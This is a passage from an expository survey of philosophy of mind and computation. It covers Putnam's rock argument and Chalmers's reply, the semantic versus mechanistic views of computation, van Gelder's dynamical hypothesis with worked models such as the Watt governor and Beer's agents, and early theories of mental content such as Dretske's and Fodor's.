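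Searle moves too quickly from "not a physical property" to "relative to an observer". A colony of bacteria and an unpaid debt can both grow exponentially, although they have no physical feature in common, and the bacteria do so whether or not anyone is counting. Searle would reply that he accepts that patterns exist, and he allows that scientists might find events in his brain with the same structure as a text editor. But he thinks computing also requires someone to interpret the pattern as a computation. A functionalist can accept his definition of "computing" and say that the pattern is enough for a mind. This answer works only if there is a fact about which patterns a thing has, and Putnam had tried to prove that there is no useful fact of this kind.

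### A rock for four minutes

In the 1960s, Putnam suggested that mental states are states of a machine table. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued against this idea with a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a table that specifies which state follows which.

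Putnam assumes that such a system is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always change it slightly. Between 12:00 and 12:04, a rock therefore passes through a series of total states without repeating any. Let r₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to r₄. Because no state recurs, these four sets do not overlap.

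Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also alternates between A and B. Another automaton goes from A to B to C and stays there. The rock does the same if we define A as r₁, B as r₂, and C as "r₃ or r₄".

| Minute | Rock | First automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | A | A |
| 2 | r₂ | B | B |
| 3 | r₃ | A | C |
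| 4 | r₄ | B | C |

The method works for any table and any number of steps. If having a mind meant implementing the right automaton of this kind, the rock would have a mind. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, by the philosopher Oron Shagrir, points out that a single brain would also implement infinitely many automata and so have infinitely many minds.

Putnam admits that a rock cannot implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because it does not respond in the right way. But he argues that anything that does respond in the right way implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism.

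Many people feel that the rock matches the automaton only because of the definitions chosen. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that a list of whole numbers could "implement" any program by the same method, with one number for each step. Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, adds that the rule for reading bits off a chip is fixed before any program runs, whereas one can read the rock only after working out what the automaton does. Both points are right, but they concern how people find the match, and a functionalist also needs to say what the rock itself lacks.

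### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that the rock's history matches the table only for the transitions that actually happened. For a system to implement an automaton, it must be true for every line of the table that if the system were in the first state, it would go into the second.

The rock fails in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have entered none of the states in r₃. Putnam can derive the rock's state in the third minute from its state in the second only by assuming what the surroundings were like during the third. Second, most tables contain lines that a particular run never uses. If the first automaton had two more states, with C leading to D and D to A, nothing in the rock's four minutes would correspond to them.

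Chalmers then shows that a slightly better rock would pass. It needs a *clock*, which is any part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which is any part that stays where one sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's first four states count as A, B, A and B. With the dial at 2, they count as C, D, A and B. Every line of the table now holds, including those the rock never uses. (The clock has to run for ever, or the last state would have no successor.)

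He takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Their states follow one another in a fixed order, like the frames of a video recording, whereas a person would have acted differently in other circumstances.

Inputs help less than one might expect. One device might output 0 whatever number it receives, while a second checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, one can group its states so that it implements the second, even though it does no arithmetic. This is possible because its record distinguishes every situation that the second device could be in.

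Chalmers therefore divides the state itself into parts. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, each state is a list of values, and the rules specify how each value depends on the others. In a small example, there are two values, X and Y, each 0 or 1. At every step X takes the old value of Y, and Y takes the opposite of the old value of X. Starting from 0 and 0, the pair goes through four states and returns to the beginning:

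| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

If these were four undivided states, the rock with a clock would implement them. But Chalmers requires a separate region of the system for each value, say the left half of the rock for X and the right half for Y. If someone had altered only the right half at step 1, the left half would have had to change at step 2. Two clocks side by side fail this test, since altering one would not affect the other. An automaton with a hundred such parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the system would have to move to the correct next state from every one of them. A brain or a computer can have this kind of organisation, but there is no reason to think that a rock or Searle's wall does.

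### Cases that remain

Chalmers's definition still allows some false matches. If every part of a system recorded the previous state of every other part, one could again group the states to fit any table. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. No such system will ever exist, but Chalmers accepts that it would meet his definition and thinks it should not count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, without saying exactly what "uniform" means.

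Chalmers's definition may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data around, so a value may have no fixed region of its own. He suggests that in these cases the machine implements one automaton directly and a second through a mathematical relation to the first.

Every object still implements some simple automaton. A rock, for example, implements the automaton with one state that never changes. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir considers this harmless, because every object also has a mass and mass is still objective. Some critics want a further rule that the physical states in a group must resemble one another. Shagrir replies that anyone who still believes rocks implement everything must give a new proof, and he knows of none.

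Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relies only on the claim that every open system goes through the steps of a single run of a program over a limited time, which is weaker than Putnam's claim. Even this is a problem for anyone who thinks that running a program produces experience. Tim Maudlin had asked in 1989 whether blocking an idle connection could change what a system feels. Blocking the connection changes what the system would have done in other circumstances, and so which automaton it implements, but it doesn't change anything that actually happens. The objection has less force against the view that running a program produces understanding, because a person who gives one correct answer in Chinese, but would have given the same answer to any question, does not understand Chinese.

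Chalmers concludes that Searle's argument fails because whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter. Observers can only choose which of the system's automata to talk about. In the Chinese Room, he argues, the man's brain implements one automaton and the marks on paper implement another, since altering one mark would change what happens to the rest. He would therefore expect the room to contain two minds. This supports the virtual mind reply by identifying a second causal system in the room, but it still assumes that the right organisation is enough for a mind.

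### One gate, two functions

Chalmers's conditions do not remove one kind of indeterminacy. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and treats anything from 1 to 4 volts as low and anything from 5 to 9 volts as high. Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
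| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for "and"; the last is the one for "or". Both readings fit everything the gate does or would do. Swapping the labels changes the function of twelve of the sixteen possible two-input gates.

The effect carries over to larger circuits. If one swaps the labels 0 and 1 on a circuit that adds four-digit binary numbers and drops any final carry, it computes x + y + 1 instead of x + y. For example, entering 2 (0010) and 3 (0011) now means applying the voltages that used to stand for 13 (1101) and 12 (1100). The circuit adds these to make 25, drops the carry of 16 and is left with 9 (1001). Under the swapped labels, this output is 0110, or 6.

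Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and others conclude that computation presupposes representation. On this *semantic view*, which function the gate computes depends on what its voltages stand for. Suppose two simple creatures each have such a gate between their eyes and their legs. In the first, an eye that detects light sends a high voltage, and a high output starts the legs, so the creature walks only if both eyes detect light. In the second, an eye that detects light sends a low voltage, and a low output starts the legs, so the creature walks if either eye detects light. To explain their behaviour, one has to describe the gate as computing "and" in the first creature and "or" in the second.

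Shagrir uses a pair of cases like this against Frances Egan in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that facts outside the gate make the difference, but argues that these are ordinary causal facts about how voltages at the sensors affect behaviour, not facts about what represents what. She seems right about the two creatures, since we can describe how their eyes and legs are wired without saying that anything represents light.

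### Computation without representation

Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic view* defines computation without appealing to representation. A digit is a state that the mechanism distinguishes from others, and a computing system is one whose function is to process digits by rules that depend only on those differences. On this view, the gate performs one computation, which produces a high voltage when both inputs are high. People can label that computation either "and" or "or".

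This view has the advantage of avoiding a circular explanation. Many cognitive scientists hope to explain how brains represent things partly by what brains compute. They cannot do so if a brain computes something only because its states already represent things.

The disadvantage is that the mechanistic view leaves out distinctions that people usually make. People may say that a circuit computes x + y rather than x + y + 1, but the mechanism does not determine which. The appeal to "function" also partly revives Searle's objection that computation depends on an observer. A heart's function does not depend on anyone's opinion, and a brain's may not either, but a chip has its function because people built it for a purpose.

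Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that a computing system must implement some formal structure, but does not think this is enough. He designed a network to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each unit stands for a square, and the network settles into a state that solves the puzzle. The mathematics came from the study of spin glasses, disordered magnetic materials whose particles settle into stable arrangements in the same way. Physicists describe the network as computing, but not the magnet. This is evidence about how physicists talk, and a mechanist could explain it by saying that the magnet has no function. Whatever the explanation, physicists do not use "computing" to mean causal organisation alone.

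### A neural network on a digital chip

When a neural network runs as a program on a digital chip, groups of bits stand for its activations and weights.

The bits alone do not determine which number they represent. In a common format for fractions, a particular pattern of 32 bits represents 0.5, but the same pattern read as a whole number represents 1,056,964,608. The chip's circuits narrow the choice, because when they multiply two such patterns, the result is correct if the patterns are read as fractions and usually wrong if they are read as whole numbers.

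On the mechanistic view, the chip therefore carries out the network's calculations whether or not the activations represent anything. On the semantic view, we cannot fully say what the network computes until we know what its states represent. If a pattern stands for elephants only because researchers interpret it that way, the network detects elephants only relative to their interpretation.

On Chalmers's account, the network has a definite causal structure of its own even when it runs on a chip, because changing one stored activation would change later ones as the network's equations require. The chip may store that activation in different places at different times, so his two-stage treatment applies here.

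### Lerchner's mapmaker

Searle's argument has returned in the debate about conscious AI. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no program could ever be conscious, however complex it is. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports, does not speak for the company. The argument runs roughly as follows:

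1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously.
2. Computation needs a finite set of symbols, so someone has to decide which ranges of voltage count as the same symbol.
3. Only a being with experiences, a "mapmaker", can do this, because concepts come from experience.
4. Computation therefore depends on consciousness and cannot produce it.

Lerchner applies this to neural networks too, since their numbers come from a finite set of bit patterns. A robot body would not help, for much the same reason Searle gave in 1980. On Lerchner's view, an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup.

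The second step is doubtful. Lerchner accepts that a transistor settles into stable states, but says that it is the mapmaker who treats 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol. Yet if the next transistor responds in the same way to both voltages, the circuit groups them too, and would do so even if nobody understood it. People choose the label "1", but a functionalist needs only the grouping. Lerchner also points out that one series of voltages could represent a melody or share prices. As with Hofstadter's hyphens, this leaves the meaning open but does not affect the causal structure, which is what functionalists think matters for consciousness.

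The last step has a separate problem. People also need concepts to describe digestion, but stomachs digested food before anyone had those concepts. To reach the conclusion, Lerchner has to show that the process itself, and not just its description as a computation, depends on a mapmaker.

Lerchner agrees that materials other than biological ones might support consciousness, and denies only that a program could be what makes a system conscious. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, calls it absurd to say that machine consciousness is impossible, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains. This objection doesn't address his claim about programs.

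*The Idealized Mind* (2025) brings a similar charge against theories of the brain. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* maintains that Egan confuses a computational model with the system it describes, which she denies. A model can have features that its target lacks. But even if all computational descriptions depend on a way of looking at a system, such descriptions can still be informative. Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that once the context fixes how to regard a system, whether it implements a particular computation is a substantial question. Similarly, a train has a speed only relative to something else, but once that is fixed, the speed does not depend on how anyone sees the train.

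## 1990 to 2005: cognition as a dynamical system

Most people in these disputes, whether they favoured symbols or networks, assumed that the mind computes and argued about what computing involves. In the early 1990s Tim van Gelder, who had replied to Fodor and McLaughlin about structure in networks, began to doubt that the mind computes. He proposed that the mathematics physicists use to describe planets and pendulums might describe thinking better than the theory of computation does.

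### The states of a pendulum

To predict how a pendulum will swing, we need its angle and speed at some moment. These two numbers are the pendulum's *state*, and all the possible pairs make up its *state space*, which we can draw as a plane. As the pendulum swings, its state moves along a path called a *trajectory*. Friction makes each swing smaller, so the path spirals inwards to the point where the pendulum hangs still. That point is an *attractor*, because trajectories that start nearby end up there.

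The pendulum's length is a *parameter*, which affects the motion without being affected by it. If two pendulums hang from one loose beam, each shakes the beam and so changes how the other swings. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, defines two systems as *coupled* when some parameters of each depend on the state of the other.

In these terms, van Gelder held that cognition is movement through a state space. But a Turing machine also moves through one, as Marco Giunti had shown and van Gelder accepted in *The Proper Treatment of Cognition* (1992). The state of the machine that added 2 and 3 consists of the marks on its tape, the position of its head and the letter A, B or C, and its table determines the next state. The contrast therefore has to be between kinds of dynamical system, and in 1998 van Gelder drew it in terms of distance. A pendulum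 at 10 degrees behaves much like one at 11 degrees, and how far it moves depends on how much time passes. In the adding machine, state B is no nearer to A than to C, and it makes no difference whether a step takes a second or a year.

### Two ways to steady an engine

A steam engine in a cotton mill should run at a steady speed, although workers connect and disconnect looms and the boiler pressure varies. Van Gelder compared two devices that could adjust the steam. As Wheeler reports, the computational one would follow a procedure:

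1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change it needs, calculate how far to turn the throttle valve, and turn it.
4. Go back to step 1.

The other device is the centrifugal governor that James Watt used in the eighteenth century. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage from the arms closes the throttle. When the engine slows, the arms sink and the throttle opens.

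Each arm is a pendulum on a turning spindle. If θ is its angle from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine, then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

The left side is the arm's acceleration. On the right:

- (nω)² cos θ sin θ is the outward effect of the spinning, where n is the gearing between engine and spindle.
- (g/l) sin θ is the pull of gravity back down, where g is the strength of gravity and l the length of the arm.
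- r dθ/dt is friction at the hinges, which stops the arm from swinging for ever.

At a steady speed, the first two terms cancel. With arms 20 centimetres long, the arms settle at 40 degrees when the spindle turns at 8 radians a second (about 76 turns a minute) and at 61 degrees when it turns at 10. If the speed jumps from 8 to 10, the arms start at 40 degrees and accelerate upwards, closing the throttle as they rise, so the engine begins to slow before the arms reach 61 degrees.

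Engine speed is a parameter of Watt's governor, and the throttle setting, which depends on the governor's arms, is a parameter of the engine. The device has no separate steps of measurement and calculation, and its parts do not pass numbers to one another. Van Gelder suggested that a mind might be related to its surroundings in the same way.

The governor does not contain a desired speed either. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) points out that it does not hold the speed constant, contrary to the usual description. A heavier load needs more steam, so the throttle must stay further open. This requires the arms to stay lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little slower.

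### The dynamical hypothesis

In 1998 van Gelder stated the *dynamical hypothesis* in two parts:

- **The nature hypothesis** is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, in the sense that involves distances. More exactly, for every kind of cognitive performance, the agent contains or takes part in some such system, and the performance is that system's behaviour.
- **The knowledge hypothesis** is that scientists can and should explain cognition with dynamical models and the mathematics that goes with them.

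The hypothesis covers people and other animals, but not artificial minds. Its variables need not be the firing rates of neurons. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, for example, had modelled a decision as a set of preferences that rise and fall as attention shifts, until one crosses a threshold. Van Gelder was optimistic about the hypothesis mainly because thinking takes place in real time, whereas the classical account reduces time to an order of steps. He presented the hypothesis as a question for experiments to settle.

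Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, had already objected to van Gelder's use of the governor. Van Gelder wrote that cognitive systems might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine. But a Turing machine is a mathematical object that defines an exact class of systems, while the governor is one device, with no rule for deciding what else is "relevantly similar" to it. Eliasmith concludes that the governor can only be an example, and that connectionists were already familiar with its lessons, such as that a system can do a job without manipulating symbols. This seems right, because the governor can make the hypothesis intelligible, but only models of what people and animals do can support it. Even Beer, a leading supporter, considers the idea of a dynamical system too weak on its own to be a theory of anything, and the research too varied for one hypothesis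 to cover (*On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*).

### Wagging fingers

People can wag their index fingers in phase, with both moving inwards and then outwards, or in antiphase, like windscreen wipers. Scott Kelso found that if they start in antiphase and speed up, they suddenly switch to the in-phase pattern without meaning to. When they slow down again, they don't switch back.

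Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz explained this in 1985 with one variable, the *relative phase* φ, which is 0° for the in-phase pattern and 180° for antiphase:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Suppose a is 1 and a small disturbance has moved φ from 180° to 170°. At a slow pace, with b at 1, the right side of the equation is 0.51, so φ grows back towards 180°. At a fast pace, with b at 0.2, it is −0.04, so φ shrinks, slowly at first, until it reaches 0°. Antiphase is an attractor only while b is more than a quarter of a, but the in-phase pattern is an attractor at every speed, which is why fingers that have switched to it stay in phase when they slow down.

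The model also implied that antiphase movements should become more variable just before the switch, because the attractor is weakening, and later experiments confirmed this. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey found the same switch when two people each swung a leg while watching the other, even though the coupling between them was visual.

The equation has no terms for muscles or nerves, and it does not explain what produces the pattern. Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations do identify the parts of a mechanism and what they do, and counts the next two models among them.

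### Reaching for the wrong lid

An experimenter hides a toy under lid A several times, and a baby of about nine months finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides it under lid B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby reaches for A. Jean Piaget, who discovered this *A-not-B error*, thought that babies of this age do not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do with it.

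Thelen and colleagues, in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), question whether the error reveals anything about concepts of objects. In their model, every direction x in which the baby could reach has an activation u, and the baby reaches where activation peaks. The equation, which Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, sets out, is

τ du/dt = −u + h + S + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′)) dx′.

Here τ sets how quickly activation changes, and h is a negative resting level. S is the input from the lids, the sight of the toy being hidden and the memory of earlier reaches. The last term makes active directions support their neighbours and suppress distant ones.

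A version with a single direction shows how development could matter. Suppose that the direction adds 1.5 to its own input whenever u is above zero, and that seeing the toy hidden adds 3 to the same input.

| | Younger baby, h = −2 | Older baby, h = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| While the toy is in view, u heads for | −2 + 3 + 1.5 = 2.5 | −1 + 3 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| After it disappears, u heads for | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
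| Result | falls below zero, loses its own support and fades | stays above zero |

Activation for B lasts through the delay in the older baby, but in the younger baby it has faded by the time the lids come within reach, so the memory of reaching for A determines where the younger baby reaches.

Experiments that Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues published in 1999 favour this account. Babies made the error even when the experimenter only waved the lids and hid nothing, so a false belief about a hidden object could not be the whole cause. Babies who sat for the A trials and stood for the B trials mostly reached correctly, as one would expect if they were partly remembering a movement. Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, question how embodied the model is. The objection has some force, since the equation represents directions of reaching as numbers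 and does not include the arm itself.

### Circles and diamonds

Randall Beer went further and built whole agents in simulation. Fitzpatrick's *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* describes one of these agents and repeats Beer's experiment. The agent slides left and right along the floor as a circle or diamond falls towards it, and must catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven sensors measure distances along rays pointing upwards. They feed five fully interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. A program evolves the connections. It starts with random ones, keeps the agents that do best, varies them slightly and repeats this for thousands of generations.

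Successful agents first move towards the object, whatever its shape, and then stay or leave. In an analysis published in 2003, Beer tracked the object's height, the agent's position and one neuron's output as parts of a single system. He wrote that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises only when the body moves in its surroundings, so the network on its own does not "know" one from the other.

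Fitzpatrick's own agents distinguished diamonds from circles by width. The diamonds were 42.4 units wide and the circles 30, and the agents avoided a circle as wide as a diamond and caught a diamond as narrow as a circle. The activity of all five inner neurons varied with the shape, but only two of them affected the agent's choice when disturbed, and only during a short period. Neural activity that correlates with a shape may therefore play no part in distinguishing shapes.

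### Does the arm stand for the speed?

Van Gelder gave two reasons for denying that the governor's arm angle represents the speed of the engine. First, the two match only when the speed is steady. Just after the jump from 8 to 10 radians a second, the arms are still at the angle for 8. Second, the angle affects the speed as well as being affected by it, so "standing for" seems too simple a description.

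William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does stand for the speed. A spinning wheel cannot turn a valve by the right amount directly, so Watt added the arms, whose angle varies with the speed and can move the valve. The angle carries information about the speed, and another part of the machine uses it to control the speed. Van Gelder's reasons don't refute this. A thermometer moved from ice to hot tea also takes time to catch up, and the metal strip in a thermostat both responds to the temperature of a room and changes it, yet both stand for temperature.

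But Bechtel's definition is easy to satisfy. The arm represents speed much as a fuel gauge represents petrol, and someone who knows the equation can predict everything the governor does without describing the arm as a representation. Eliasmith adds that van Gelder himself could not keep to a strict position. Van Gelder knew that psychology without representations had already failed in behaviourism, and he allowed that attractors or trajectories might serve as representations in dynamical models. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not count as representational if the term is applied so broadly.

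The governor is also an unusually easy case because the engine it regulates is always present. In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called tasks "representation-hungry" if they concern things that are absent, imaginary or hard to pick out by any physical feature. Planning tomorrow's dinner is one such task, because a person cannot be coupled to a dinner that does not exist yet.

Dynamical models can handle some of these tasks, but they use inner states that look like stand-ins for things no longer in view. In the model by Thelen and colleagues, activation for location B persists after the toy is out of sight and guides the hand to where the toy was hidden. If someone had secretly moved the toy, the activation would guide the hand to the wrong place. Beer and Paul Williams later evolved agents that see one falling object and must then catch or avoid another, depending on which is bigger.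 The agent has to keep some trace of the first object's size until the second arrives. Neither model's inner states are structured like sentences. *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis* (2001) takes a similar middle position. It keeps the idea of representation in psychology but denies that brains must contain anything like the syntax of a program.

The case against representations is stronger for tasks in which the object stays in view. In *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue that Beer's agents can expose mistaken assumptions about which behaviours require representations. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, doubts that this extends to people. He imagines a child who plays the circles-and-diamonds task as a video game, makes a wrong move and knows at once that it is wrong. Beer's agent cannot recognise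 a mistake in this way, because it has no judgement apart from its movements. Explaining the child's behaviour seems to require distinguishing what she thinks from what her hand does, and Clark suspects that this will bring back talk of content.

### Computing without discrete symbols

Van Gelder called his systems "noncomputational" because he took computing to mean manipulating representations in discrete steps. Eliasmith objects that Busemeyer and Townsend, like connectionists, describe their own continuous models as computational. There are also mathematical results about what such systems can compute.

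Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied *recurrent* networks, in which activity can return to units it has already passed through. Each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1. They proved that such a network, with a fixed number of units and weights that are fractions, can compute anything a Turing machine can.

The network stores its tape in the base-four digits of an activation, q. Each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, and each 1 becomes the digit 3. For the string 1, 0, 1, q is 0.313 in base four, which equals 55/64.

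- To read the first symbol, a unit computes 4q − 2. The result is 1.44, which the unit cuts to 1, the correct symbol. If the string had started with 0, the result would have been zero or less.
- To remove that symbol, another unit computes 4q − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base four and stands for the remaining string, 0, 1.
- To put the 1 back, a unit computes q/4 + 3/4, which returns 55/64.

Two such numbers, one for each side of the head, make a complete tape.

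If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can do more than a Turing machine. One weight could contain a digit for every program, 1 if the program eventually halts and 0 if it does not, and the network would solve the halting problem by reading the right digit. For any set of yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols, some network of this kind can answer them all given enough time, but the answers are already in the weight. Martin Davis objected that such a network produces something uncomputable only because someone has put something uncomputable into it, and nobody knows how to make or measure a weight with infinitely many correct digits.

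Noise removes even the computing power that fractions give a network. After ten symbols, the last digit contributes less than one part in a million, so noise of that size erases it. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that networks with realistic noise in their units can do no more than machines with a fixed, finite memory, the same class in which Kleene had placed networks of logical neurons without a tape. Brains are noisy, so their continuous quantities give no reason to think that they can compute more than a Turing machine.

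This shows only that a system without discrete symbols can still compute, not that a brain or a governor is a computer. Sometimes a system fits both a dynamical and a computational description. In 2007 Beer and two colleagues evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, although the pairing kept reversing. In an agent with three inner neurons, the state returned to a few small regions of its state space after each smell or taste. By treating these regions as the states of a machine table, the researchers produced a short table that described how the agent learned. Mitchell had argued in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* (1998) that cognitive science needs both kinds of theory and, above all, an explanation of how structures that process information arise in dynamical systems.

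### Elman's networks

The linguist Jeffrey Elman brought the two traditions together in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). His network received a sentence one word at a time and had to predict the next word. After each word, it copied the activations of its hidden units into a set of *context units*, which fed back into the hidden units along with the next word. The network's response to a word therefore depended on the words before it.

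Elman trained the network on 10,000 two- and three-word sentences made from 29 words, such as "woman smash plate". As in Hinton's family-tree network, the input did not show which items were alike, but the hidden patterns fell into groups that separated nouns from verbs, living things from objects, and people from animals. When Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training the network, the patterns for "zog" resembled those for "man" because "zog" appeared in the same places.

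In later work Elman used sentences with clauses inside them, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict the plural verb "feed", the network has to keep track of "boys" while it processes "who Mary chases". Elman plotted the hidden activations as a trajectory and found that singular and plural subjects produced slightly different paths until the verb. He came to think of a word as pushing the network's state in a certain direction, and of grammar as the shape of the space the state moves through.

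This network was a dynamical system by van Gelder's standard, and also a connectionist one whose patterns carried information about grammar. It offered an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn by showing how structure could affect processing without symbols placed side by side, although only for a tiny artificial language. Like Hinton's network, it had no contact with the things its inputs named, so nothing connected its pattern for "plate" to actual plates.

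### Trajectories in brains and trained networks

Neuroscientists can now record hundreds of neurons at once and treat their joint activity as a point moving through a state space. In an experiment published in 2025, Emily Oby and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex, then offered them rewards for producing a sequence of activity in reverse. The monkeys could not do it. The brain's wiring apparently constrained the order of the states, as one would expect if the activity follows a law like the pendulum's.

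In 2024, Amit Vinograd, Aditya Nair and colleagues tested an attractor directly by using light to activate selected neurons in mice. Earlier recordings had suggested that activity in part of the mouse hypothalamus settles along a line, and that its position on the line correlates with how aggressive the animal is. Activating some neurons moved the activity to a new position on the line, where it stayed, and further pulses moved it further along. When the researchers activated other neurons, the activity left the line but soon returned to it.

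The same methods work on artificial networks. Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo trained recurrent networks on a range of small tasks and reported in 2024 that the networks reused the same dynamical parts across tasks. For example, several tasks that required remembering a direction relied on one ring-shaped attractor. Removing a cluster of units impaired performance on the tasks that depended on the corresponding part. All three groups explain behaviour with attractors and trajectories, but researchers in this field usually call their subject "computation through dynamics", so van Gelder's opposition between computation and dynamics has largely disappeared from practice.

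### Contact and content

The dynamical account has an advantage over the classical one in explaining how a mind is connected to the world. SHRDLU's symbol `block` had no link to any physical block, and Searle's critics had to propose adding a camera to provide such a link. Beer's equations include the falling object from the start, because its position is one of the variables that determine what happens next.

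Coupling is not enough for meaning, however, since the earth and the moon are coupled and neither is about the other. A dynamicist can either add a further condition that a coupled system must meet to have content, or hold that a good explanation does not need content. The second option works for the governor and nearly works for Fitzpatrick's agents, since deciding whether their neurons represent diamonds or wide things would not help anyone predict what the agents do.

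Coupling describes human thought less well, because people often think about things they have no contact with. Two things can be coupled only if both exist. Someone who stays out of the cellar for fear of ghosts is coupled to the stairs, the darkness and the door, but not to a ghost.

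## From 1981: theories of what gives an inner state its content

If neither coupling with the world nor rules for changing symbols are enough for content, something else must make a state in someone's head a thought about Paris. Since about 1980, philosophers have proposed several answers. Most have tried to explain content without mentioning meaning or understanding, because explaining it by someone's interpretation would again require Hobbes's inner reader.

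Such a theory must also allow for mistakes. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that people explain failures by false beliefs. For example, a man reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left because he thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is. A theory on which no state could be wrong would rule out such explanations.

### Horses and cows on dark nights

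Smoke from a window makes it more likely that the house is on fire, whether or not anyone sees the smoke. In 1981 Fred Dretske based a theory of content on this kind of connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that he took the idea from the mathematical theory of information. In the theory's simplest form, a state means what it reliably indicates. Dretske himself set a strict standard, by which a state carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse, given the state and the background conditions, is 1.

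Suppose a woman has a brain state, H, that occurs when she sees a horse and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. Out of 100 occurrences of H, horses cause 95 and cows cause 5.

| Candidate content of H | Times it is true when H occurs |
|---|---|
| a horse | 95 |
| a horse, or a cow on a dark night | 100 |
| a horse-like pattern of light on the retina | 100 |

H is supposed to mean "horse", but that candidate has the lowest score. If H means "a horse, or a cow on a dark night", the woman is right about the cow. Adding the cause of every other apparent mistake to the list makes those cases correct too, so she can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Accepting 95 per cent reliability does not solve it, because the longer list still scores higher. Nor is high reliability necessary for content. Shea notes that an animal may treat a faint sign as a warning of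 a predator, although the predator is seldom there, because ignoring the sign could be fatal.

Dretske suggested that H gets its content while the woman is learning to recognise horses and a teacher is correcting her. On his view, if a cow causes H later, she has made a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that if a cow had come along on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused H too, so H already indicated "horse or cow" then.

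Fodor's own solution is *asymmetric dependence*, which he first published in 1987 and refined in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cows cause H only because they look like horses in the dark. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped causing H, perhaps because the lighting improved, horses would still cause it. The link between cows and H depends on the link between horses and H, and not the other way round, so H means "horse" and an H caused by a cow is a mistake.

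The pattern on the retina is harder to exclude, since both horses and cows cause H by way of such patterns. Fodor replied that horses produce an open-ended variety of patterns, and that the link between horses and H would survive the loss of any one of them. This may be right, but he does not explain why the dependence holds. If someone trains a network to pick out photographs of horses, its mistakes about cows depend on its correct answers because the trainer rewarded it for identifying horses. The training then seems to explain the content better than the resulting dependence does.

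### Dancing bees and snapping frogs

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood. *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to inner states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories make content depend at least partly on functions. This helps explain mistakes, because a thing can fail to perform its function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, and a state whose function is to track horses can occur when there is no horse.

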